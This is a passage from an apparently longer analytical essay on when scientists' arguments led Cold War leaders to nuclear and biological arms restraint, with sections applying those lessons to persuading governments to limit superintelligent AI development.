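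It is equally unknown whether Stalin would have responded to Bohr's proposal. His spies had already told him about the bomb project, so he would have learned little from an official approach except that his allies were willing to talk. After the war, the Joint Chiefs opposed unilateral disclosure of atomic secrets because other countries might see it as weakness, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 69-71 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). By 1949 a United Nations committee had voted 7 to 2, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against, that there was no point in discussing the existing control proposals further. Bohr could have replied that these talks took place after Hiroshima and the breakdown of the alliance, which was what he had wanted to avoid.

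In 1961, Sakharov urged Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests while the United States was also refraining from them, but Khrushchev resumed anyway. The excuse that a rival would not reciprocate is weakest in this case. Washington asked on 8 August for a standby plan to restart its own tests, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, but it did not begin testing underground again until September, after the Soviet tests.

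### Why these four are famous

Historians remember these appeals partly because they failed and the arms race followed. Suppose half of all such warnings succeed, but historians write about 90% of the failures and only 10% of the successes. Out of 100 warnings, readers would learn of 45 failures and 5 successes, and would conclude that only 10% of warnings work. These numbers are invented, but the bias is real, because a warning that prevents a programme leaves no weapon for anyone to write about. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because many unsuccessful memoranda from obscure officials have surely been forgotten.

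The four cases also come from unusually difficult moments. Two took place during a world war, one in the months after a rival's first atomic test, and one during a crisis over Berlin. The website sakharov.space credits Sakharov with later persuading Khrushchev to accept the partial test ban of 1963, when relations had improved. The four failures therefore cannot show how often scientists' advice succeeds. They are better evidence of the reasons leaders gave for rejecting it, though those reasons may be incomplete, as the brief note from Hyde Park shows.

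In August 1939 Albert Einstein, prompted by Szilard, signed a letter telling Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that the new physics needed the government's attention (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). Roosevelt received it in October and ordered action. *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) traces the letter to the fear that Germany might build a bomb first. In 1945 Szilard helped write the Franck Report, which asked the government to limit its use of the weapon he had urged it to consider. Only the 1939 warning, which urged a president to keep up with a rival, led to action. The comparison proves little by itself, because much else had changed in six years, including the president and the cost of the project.

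## Cases in which argument helped produce restraint

The scientists who warned Roosevelt, Truman and Khrushchev sought restraint over weapons that those leaders badly wanted. Experts have had more success when leaders wanted a weapon less. In 1963, 1969 and 1972 the United States accepted limits that scientists had urged for years, twice in treaties with the Soviet Union. Each time it kept something that served much the same purpose, and the scientists' arguments were not the only reason for its decision.

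### Nixon and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the American biological weapons programme in 1963 while advising the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He was struck by how cheap the weapons were. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from them, and by perfecting them it would show poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale. More than 5,000 scientists signed a petition he promoted against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

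Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, a Harvard colleague who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. According to the Nixon Foundation, the two men discussed the subject after a chance meeting at an airport. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* describes a close relationship lasting decades and lists papers that Meselson wrote for Kissinger. The archive's page on the Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969 includes one that he circulated privately in September 1969.

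The official review began in the Pentagon. The first document in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* is a memorandum from Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asking the National Security Council to look at the weapons immediately. Kissinger obtained Nixon's approval for a study and extended its deadline to 5 October because the Pentagon was slow to contribute. At the end of that month, senior officials discussed the result for 90 minutes and asked for seven changes. The Council met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later, about seven months after Laird's request.

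The reviewers had few fixed positions to overcome. In the State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, Kissinger's staff wrote that the United States had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons. Nixon said in his public statement (Meselson CBW Archive, 1969) that nobody had reviewed the subject for more than 15 years.

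Laird had also told his staff to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare", because it lumped two programmes together. Nixon's formal decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), begins by abolishing the phrase. Separating the programmes let Nixon give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones, which the armed forces valued more.

The military's low opinion of biological weapons made Nixon's decision to give them up much easier. Germs take days to work and depend on the weather, so a commander can't plan a battle around them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some offensive research as insurance, but no major branch of the forces had built its careers on germs as the Air Force had on bombers. The United States didn't need germs for deterrence either. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anybody used them against the United States,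 it would answer with nuclear weapons. Truman had rejected a similar argument in 1950, when opponents of the hydrogen bomb said the existing arsenal was enough.

Nixon gave up the biological stockpile and all biological weapons research except for defence. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, renouncing only their first use, and US forces kept using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His decision left the status of toxins unsettled, because officials disagreed about whether poisons that living things produce, but that cannot reproduce, counted as biological weapons. Meselson circulated another paper in January 1970, and Nixon gave up toxins the next month. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes the toxin decision to Meselson alone, which is probably too strong, since some officials already agreed with him. Kissinger had told Soviet scientists in 1967 that a serious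 outsider could decide the matter when a president's advisers disagreed, and Meselson seems to have been such an outsider.

Compliance was imperfect. Thomas Karamessines, a former head of the CIA's secret operations, told the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, that one of the agency's divisions might still have had a small amount of the banned material. The quantity was trivial, but the case shows that an agency can fail to carry out even an order its government has publicised.

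There are several explanations besides Meselson's influence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* favours the explanation that American planners feared hostile countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". Meselson himself made that argument, so it hardly competes with his influence. The budget was tight in 1969, but the programme was too small for savings to explain much. Nixon also had a political motive, since critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing germ warfare was an easy way to look humane. Meselson seems to have supplied a good reason for a decision that required little sacrifice from the government.

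### McNamara's lunch with Kosygin

President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, which American officials cited as a reason for MIRVs. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought such defences were self-defeating because the other side would add enough warheads to overwhelm them, usually for less money. Both sides would then have more weapons and be no safer. Defences were also expensive. Cleveland (1967), in *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967*, had told America's allies that a system might cost from about $4 billion to $40 billion.

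Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records what each side said. At lunch on 23 June, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin seems to have understood this as a proposal to limit only defensive weapons, and asked what mankind could hope to gain from that. Johnson tried to correct him in the afternoon, but Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. He considered this a commercial approach to the subject.

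In Read's account, Kosygin said at lunch only that he did not quite agree. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes him as infuriated, because he thought it irresponsible and immoral to give up defence in favour of attack. Kosygin's country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and McNamara was asking him to leave its cities open to attack on the basis of a theory. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, gave what TIME's *Foreign Relations* called the standard answer, that the Soviet Union needed protection from American missiles.

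Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin answered that talk of cutting military budgets could only be "academic" while the Vietnam War continued, and he wanted the Middle East settled too. By this point he was setting conditions for discussing missile defence and no longer disputing the theory behind it.

The setting may have harmed McNamara's case. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported a conversation with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, in a letter of 4 August (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought Johnson had made a mistake in asking McNamara to speak in front of so many people, and had found McNamara much more convincing in private. He added that Soviet opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat could not dispute. Thompson noted that the lunch ended before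 McNamara finished.

That September the Johnson administration approved its own missile defence. TIME's *Defense* described the administration as discouraged by the Soviet response and worried about China. McNamara had advised Johnson against a full system even though, according to the State Department, he feared that Congress might "crucify" him for it. He then had to announce a smaller version himself, so in the short run his failure with Kosygin also weakened his position in Washington.

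### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

In December 1967 seven Americans, among them Kissinger, spent three days in Moscow with Soviet scientists and academics. They met under Pugwash, a movement that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records that the Americans set out the case against missile defences that Kosygin had rejected. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, said that missile defences and multiple warheads were each spurring development of the other. George Rathjens confirmed that America's new multiple warheads were a response to Soviet defences, and admitted that his country might be overreacting. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, said it was easier to stop something that had not yet started.

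The Soviet participants responded better than Kosygin had. Their own agenda included ways to reduce ABM systems and keep them "thin". Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss attack and defence together, which he thought was new, although McNamara had done the same at Glassboro six months earlier. But the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called Vietnam a great gulf between the two sides, and the Americans spent much of the second day answering questions about the war.

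Kissinger heard these arguments and was not persuaded. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", since it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, traces how the government reached a treaty anyway, largely through bargaining and miscalculation.

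Nixon and Kissinger planned a missile defense system called Safeguard, with 12 sites, partly as a bargaining chip to obtain limits on Soviet missiles. Congress disliked it, and in August 1969 Vice President Agnew had to break a tie in the Senate. In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital, and the Soviet negotiators accepted. Burr suspects that the White House had expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped the administration win money for more sites.

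The Americans then spent more than a year trying to back out of their own offer. They proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union, then three to one, then two to one. Kissinger's staff calculated in January 1971 that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence. That August Kissinger admitted that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites" but had to defend them because the administration had asked Congress for them. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted complaints about a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". In 1974 the two governments cut the number to one each.

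In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defence and agreed not to develop defences based at sea, in the air or in space. They kept their offensive missiles and could still research lasers fired from fixed sites on land. Agreement came almost five years after the Glassboro summit, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

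McNamara's argument did affect the result, though mostly through people other than those he addressed. It had spread among scientists and legislators, and Burr lists concern about the arms race among the reasons Congress gave Safeguard such weak support. Congress could block Safeguard, and a good argument could persuade it because senators heard from scientists outside the government as well as from the Pentagon. In June 1972 Kissinger told Congress that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to build more missiles, which was McNamara's case almost word for word. He may have come to believe it, or found it useful for selling a treaty he had reached for other reasons.

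It is harder to tell why Soviet leaders changed their minds. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Soviet engineers may have convinced their leaders of this after McNamara had failed to. Soviet negotiators also worried about Safeguard, so their government had a reason to trade away a poor defence to stop an American one that might be better.

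### The Partial Test Ban

The campaign against nuclear testing was larger and slower. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crewman died that September. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 11,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, so parents could see evidence of harm that had already reached their own families.

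Scientists also tried to settle whether a test ban could be enforced. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva that a network of about 170 control posts could detect most tests. Within months, new American measurements showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Opponents of a ban added that a bomb exploded in a large cavity might hardly register. The argument then shifted to how many inspections each country would allow on its own territory.

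In September 1962, scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested using sealed automatic instruments to monitor a nuclear test ban, which would reduce the need for inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The idea had moved unusually directly from a scientists' meeting to a leader's offer, but the offer led nowhere. Informal contacts had also spread a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that American contacts, including Wiesner, had told Soviet representatives that three or four inspections would be enough, and he felt tricked when Washington insisted on seven or more.

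The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered nearly the same terms as the final treaty in August 1962. Sakharov says in his memoirs that he took Eisenhower's idea to the minister in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons after a colleague reminded him of it. Since the offer was old, something else must explain why Khrushchev accepted it in July 1963.

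The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an obvious possible explanation for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in June 1963 Kennedy appealed for better relations in a speech that Soviet newspapers printed. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and both leaders had reasons to put diplomatic pressure on China's nuclear programme. The United States and the Soviet Union had each just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to gain from further ones.

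Electoral gain explains little on the American side. Letters to Congress were at first heavily against the treaty, and public support reached about 80 per cent only in September, after a campaign that Kennedy encouraged. Fear of fallout had made a ban conceivable, but that fear had been strong for years without producing one.

Nine years of argument led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which ended most of the fallout. The treaty did not slow the arms race. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous programme of underground testing to win their support, and the United States exploded roughly twice as many devices after the treaty as before it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

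### How much did the scientists' networks matter?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made the strongest claim for the scientists' influence in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. He called the American arms control experts an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared knowledge and shared ideas about which policies follow from it. They worked out the theory of arms control in universities and research institutes around 1960, before governments needed it. Some then entered the Kennedy administration, and others took the ideas to the Soviet Union. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to learn about it from theories, and Adler thought this gave the theorists unusual influence.

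In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argued that contacts such as Pugwash gave Soviet scientists arguments and evidence to use at home against their own military. He also thought that outsiders could rarely reach the top of the Soviet system, but that when they did, a leader could change policy quickly. American scientists could easily find a senator who would listen, but they then needed a majority to change policy.

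Critics question whether the ideas caused the restraint or only coincided with it. In 2000, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that scholars of the end of the Cold War had credited ideas with changes that Soviet economic decline would have produced anyway. A similar doubt applies to the scientists' networks. Soviet scientists needed official approval to travel and meet foreigners, so friendly remarks about missile defence in December 1967 may have reflected a policy that was already shifting. The networks' supporters can point to Thompson's letter, in which Dobrynin described a long debate on the question within the Soviet government. The scientists' arguments could have influenced such an open debate, but the letter does not show that they did.

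### When persuasion works in international politics

In *Why Comply?* (2001), Jeffrey Checkel drew on social psychology to set out conditions under which argument is likely to change officials' minds, and applied them to Germany's and Ukraine's responses to European norms on citizenship. The table compares his conditions with the three cases. Missile defence has two columns, one for the lunch at Glassboro and one for the later contacts among scientists, because the two differed so much.

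| Persuasion is likelier when | Biological weapons, 1969 | Glassboro, 1967 | Scientists on missile defence | Test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener faces a new and uncertain situation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, after Cuba |
| The listener has few beliefs that conflict with the message | Yes | No | Partly | No, on inspections |
| The persuader has authority within the listener's own group | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
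| The persuader discusses and does not lecture | Yes | No | Yes | Mixed |
| They talk in private, away from politics | Mostly | No | Yes | Mixed |

The pattern fits Checkel's account well. Nixon's government met nearly all the conditions and decided in seven months, while Kosygin met hardly any and refused. But there are only a handful of cases, and whether they met the conditions was judged after the outcomes were known. The conditions may also result from an existing inclination to agree, since officials who have one tend to allow private, serious discussion, as Kissinger did with Meselson.

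Thomas Risse's "Let's Argue!" (2000) distinguishes arguing from bargaining. People who bargain know what they want and exchange promises and threats to get it, while people who argue are ready to change what they want if someone gives them a better reason. Risse took this idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and thought that arguing requires some shared understanding of the world and a willingness to treat the other side as an equal. Real negotiations mix the two. McNamara came to Glassboro to argue, but Kosygin's demands over Vietnam turned the discussion into bargaining.

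Risse also noticed that people who argue insincerely can become trapped by what they say. A government that defends a policy with general principles has to answer when others hold it to them. Kissinger's case for the ABM Treaty worked this way, whatever he privately believed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow tests of defences in space, and Burr records that former American negotiators undermined the attempt.

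### The same conditions applied to AI

The novelty of AI makes persuasion easier, because few officials have a settled view of superintelligence, much as Kissinger's staff found no coherent policy on germ warfare. But many officials in Washington already hold firm views about China, and their published policy is to win the AI race, which makes persuasion harder. Beijing could also refuse to discuss AI until its demands on Taiwan or chip controls were met, as Kosygin did over Vietnam.

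The condition that the persuader belong to the listener's group is especially hard for an AI adviser to meet. An American system arguing for restraint in Beijing would be in McNamara's position, however good its reasoning. It might do better by helping Chinese scientists prepare a case to put to their own leaders. A forum like Pugwash already exists for this purpose. Chinese and Western researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, but meetings of scientists can't by themselves make a leader willing to listen.

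A patient AI should do well on the remaining conditions. It could discuss the subject in private for as long as an official liked, and it could respond to opponents' technical points, which Thompson and Dobrynin could not do.

The larger obstacle is how much governments expect to gain from AI. Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals hardly wanted, and Kennedy gave up one of two ways of testing. In the two-state game, a good substitute reduces both W, the gain from winning, and L, the loss if the rival wins. If a government could get four-fifths of what it wanted without the dangerous technology, W and L would fall from 1 to 0.2. It would then join a mutual halt when C reached 1.8 instead of 9, and halt alone when C reached 3.6 instead of 18. An adviser could try to show that today's AI systems, or specialised ones, would provide most of the economic benefit. An official who believes that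 superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage will answer that these systems are no substitute for it.

Ownership also makes AI harder to restrain. Nixon could order Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare laboratory, to stop its weapons work and give it cancer research instead. The most capable AI systems belong to companies with shareholders, lenders and allies in Congress. In the debate over anti-ballistic missiles, independent critics in Congress helped stop a weapon that the White House wanted, but many of the people who speak on AI have a financial stake in the outcome.

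Restraint may be easier to achieve with AI because only a few companies, mostly in two countries, build the most capable systems, and they depend on a few chip makers. It would therefore need fewer participants than a ban on something many countries could make. Countries outside a treaty can still quickly limit its effect, as France and China did when they refused to join the 1963 test ban.

Losing control of a superintelligence would also harm the country that won the race to build it, and an official only has to accept that one point. McNamara had to persuade Kosygin of a chain of reactions, in which defences led to more warheads and more warheads to more danger. Even so, as the two-state game showed, a shared danger may not be enough to make a state halt alone. Fallout from nuclear tests was also a shared danger, but people could measure it in their children's teeth, and nobody can yet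 measure loss of control of a superintelligence in that way.

The test ban also suggests what a limited success with AI might look like. Governments would probably find it easiest to agree to limit what they could check from a distance, such as very large data centres. Developers might then put more effort into better algorithms, which inspectors can hardly see, much as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground.

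## New leaders compared with changed minds

About four months after he took office, Nixon approved the review that led him to give up biological weapons. Johnson had received the scientists' petition against the weapons two years earlier and changed nothing, although the arguments were nearly the same then.

A government's strategy can change because its leader changes his mind or because a new leader takes over after an election, a death or a coup. Proposals for AI persuasion mostly imagine changing the mind of a leader already in office. A change of leader has some advantages. A successor may want different things and may read the same evidence differently. He has also staked less on existing policy, so he can stop a race by blaming the president who launched it, without admitting a mistake of his own.

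### Leaders who died in office

It is hard to measure how much leaders matter by comparing countries before and after a change of government, because voters and plotters often remove leaders when things are already going badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the country. It identifies 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compares economic growth in the five years before and after each death.

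Growth shifted more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six others would raise growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect. But growth was as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was almost zero. A new leader therefore makes some change more likely, but doesn't improve the odds that it will be the change an adviser wants.

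The effect came from autocracies, which accounted for 29 of the deaths. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, which accounted for 22. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and undetectable in those with them. This is only weak evidence that a new leader would change little in China, where a party runs the state, because the two groups contained only 9 and 15 deaths. One of the most dramatic examples in the study is also China itself, where growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

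Jones and Olken also found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no unusual change in wars or civil conflicts after leaders died. Security is the policy area closest to a decision about racing to develop AI, so this result weakens the hope that a new leader would decide differently. The evidence is weak, though, because wars are rare and, as Jones and Olken acknowledge, 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect.

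For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,000 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 and asked which backgrounds went with starting conflicts. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start them, and so were former rebels. Horowitz and Matthew Fuhrmann found separately that former rebels were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some of this may reflect the countries more than the leaders, since a country in danger may choose a soldier, and a country that has just had a revolution will often be led by a rebel. Even so, the findings suggest that leaders bring some of their attitudes to risk with them into office, which would make those attitudes hard for an adviser to change.

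Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, asked whether foreign policy depends on the leader or on the leader's supporters. They measured changes in countries' voting in the UN General Assembly and recorded whether each new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous one. Voting changed when the supporters changed, especially in non-democracies. Mattes and colleagues therefore advise scholars to pay less attention to changes of leader as such. According to Old Dominion University, Matthew DiLorenzo and Bryan Rooney also studied turnover and found consistent effects on UN voting across a wide range of international conditions.

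If Mattes and colleagues are right, a new American president backed by the same technology companies and defence suppliers as the previous one would probably keep much of the same AI policy. Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that in democracies, the process of choosing leaders and the rules for making policy also limit how much a new government wants to change and how much it can. The title of an interview about their book, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023), makes the same claim about the United States, where the presidency had passed from Obama to Trump to Biden.

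UN votes are an easy test of whether new leaders change policy, though, because a foreign ministry can change its vote with one instruction and at almost no expense. A halt to AI development would cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars, so leadership turnover might change a state's UN votes without changing its position on a halt.

### When a field loses its star

Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, thought that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents die, and rarely because those opponents change their minds. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea in the life sciences. They compared the small fields in which 452 eminent researchers had worked before dying mid-career with similar fields whose leading researchers were still alive.

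After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 9 per cent more. Five years later, the newcomers' extra papers had made up for the collaborators' missing ones. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that ended up in the most-cited 1 per cent. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

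Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to exclude outsiders, who apparently preferred not to challenge a leading figure. A star's close colleagues could be more of an obstacle, since fewer newcomers entered when those colleagues controlled funding or access to journals.

Similarly, government officials who doubt a policy may keep quiet while the leader identified with it remains in charge, even if nobody threatens them. Under a new leader, they would be able to voice arguments they already had, but only if the old leader's lieutenants no longer controlled who was heard. This is an analogy, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to other sciences. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.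 People also change their minds, at least when the evidence is overwhelming.

### Stalin's death and the Korean armistice

By early 1953, the Korean War had been close to a stalemate for almost two years. The armistice talks had stalled over whether to send prisoners home against their will. North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, wanted to settle because American bombing was destroying his country. Stalin was in less of a hurry. In August 1952 he told Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the war was getting on the Americans' nerves and that the North Koreans had lost nothing except their casualties.

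Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Two weeks later, the new Soviet leadership decided to end the Korean War. By the end of March, the communist side had agreed to exchange sick and wounded prisoners, and Zhou Enlai had proposed that a neutral state take charge of those who refused to go home. The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July.

Stalin's colleagues probably did not change their minds in two weeks. They had probably wanted to end the war for some time but could not say so, much like the scientists who stayed out of a star's field. If so, an adviser in 1952 would have wasted his time trying to convince Stalin, but might have done some good by strengthening the colleagues' doubts.

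Washington also had a new leader. Eisenhower had promised to end the war, and he later said his hints that he might use nuclear weapons had ended it. But the clearest hints came in May, after the communists had made their main concession, so the hints can at most have hurried the final agreement. His reputation as a general probably helped him more at home, by letting him accept a divided Korea, for which Republicans would have attacked Truman.

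The arms race continued after Stalin's death. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, on a schedule that the old leadership had set. Georgy Malenkov, who had succeeded Stalin as premier, said in March 1954 that a new world war would destroy civilisation. His position was too insecure for him to keep saying so, and within weeks his colleagues made him return to the official line that only capitalism would perish. Nikita Khrushchev later used the remark against him, and Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955. Khrushchev then came to a similar view.

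### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan is the best-known example of a leader who changed his mind. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In a televised speech in January 1984 he called for dialogue and said that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this was a real change of policy, made more than a year before Gorbachev took power.

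Several events that autumn could explain the change. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. In October, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Officials also briefed him that month on the American plan for nuclear war. In November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, and intelligence later suggested that some Soviet officials had feared it was cover for a real attack. On 18 November, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so paranoid about being attacked that he ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them.

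Little of this was ordinary argument. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years, so he needed little convincing of the danger. He seems instead to have changed his estimate of how frightened his rival was. Beliefs of this kind matter most in an assurance game, and officials with firm views tend to defend them.

Reagan's shift toward negotiation can also be explained without a change of mind. He faced an election in 1984 and had reason to look less warlike. George Shultz, his Secretary of State, had been pressing for talks since early 1983. Reagan had also always said that he would negotiate once America had rebuilt its forces, and by 1984 he could claim that it had. He did not give up the new weapons or his plan for a missile defence in space. The shift was probably partly a matter of timing.

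It also achieved little at first. Three Soviet leaders died within 28 months, and in March 1985 the Politburo replaced the last of them, Konstantin Chernenko, with Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In December 1987, almost four years after Reagan's speech, he and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's change of mind had prepared the American side for an agreement, and the change of leadership in Moscow brought in someone who would sign one.

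Gorbachev was both a new leader and a convert, though he had few fixed views to abandon. In a 1994 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein called him an "uncommitted thinker" and a "motivated learner". He had spent his career on agriculture and party organisation, so he had no settled doctrine on security. He wanted to reform the economy, which gave him a reason to look for ways to spend less on weapons. On Stein's account, he learned by trying things, watching how the West responded and adjusting his ideas, with help from advisers and foreign contacts.

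At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused any deal on missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on his planned space-based missile defence, and the talks collapsed. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly in February 1987 that such a defence would never work well against a determined opponent and that the Soviet Union should drop the condition. Some of Gorbachev's own scientific advisers largely agreed. At the end of the month, Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over space defence, which opened the way to the treaty. Khrushchev, by contrast, had dismissed Sakharov's advice in 1961.

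Brooks and Wohlforth stress economic decline, which surely helped, but Chernenko governed nearly the same economy and did nothing comparable. The Politburo could have chosen an older, more conventional man in 1985. Gorbachev's learning also had limits, as his denials about biological weapons showed.

An adviser may therefore have the best chance of persuading a leader who took office recently, has not yet taken a public position and has a problem that restraint would help to solve. Such leaders are uncommon, and much of the opportunity is gone once they have announced an AI strategy and appointed people to carry it out.

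### Why a hawk may find it easier

Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, but in February 1972 he went to Beijing and met Mao Zedong. His visit gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Well before the visit, in a 1967 article, he had written that America could not leave China outside the family of nations forever. By 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border, which gave Washington and Beijing a reason to talk.

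The logic of the saying is that voters can't easily judge whether a deal with an enemy is safe, so they judge it partly by who proposes it. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a deal would be safe. A hawk would propose it half the time if it were safe and one time in twenty if it weren't. A dove would propose it 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 70 per cent of the time if it weren't. By Bayes's rule, a proposal from the hawk raises the voter's confidence to

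(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 81 per cent.

The same proposal from the dove raises it only to 37 per cent, because the dove would probably have made it anyway.

Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* with survey experiments that compared public reactions to hawkish and dovish leaders who sought reconciliation with an enemy. Hawks had the advantage at home. People had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it and were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate. The participants were ordinary citizens reacting to hypothetical leaders, so the results are more informative about the voters a president has to face than about the generals and companies that might resist a halt.

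*The Ratification Premium* (2018) finds that hawks also have an advantage over doves in getting legislatures to ratify arms control treaties, as is usually argued. The premium consists of the extra concessions that a dove has to make at home to win ratification. In 2010, for example, Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while he was seeking Senate votes for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian warheads. A president known for worrying about AI might similarly have to offer the armed forces a large military AI programme in exchange for a limit on superintelligence, which could defeat the purpose of the limit.

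Doves may have an advantage over hawks abroad, because a foreign government may reasonably suspect a trick when a hawk turns friendly. Gorbachev, West Germany's Willy Brandt and South Korea's Kim Dae-jung all moved their countries toward reconciliation with old enemies, while overtures from hawks such as Fidel Castro and Iran's Mahmoud Ahmadinejad failed. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) treats cooperation with a distrusted adversary as a gamble in which two states find out over two periods whether cooperation is possible. Voters' trust makes it easier for a leader to survive losing that gamble, but it does not make the other side cooperate.

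In 2018 commentators compared Trump's overtures to North Korea with Nixon's to China. Good Authority explained the comparison but directed readers to an article arguing that Trump could not count on a hawk's advantage with North Korea. Trump met Kim Jong-un three times in 2018 and 2019, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

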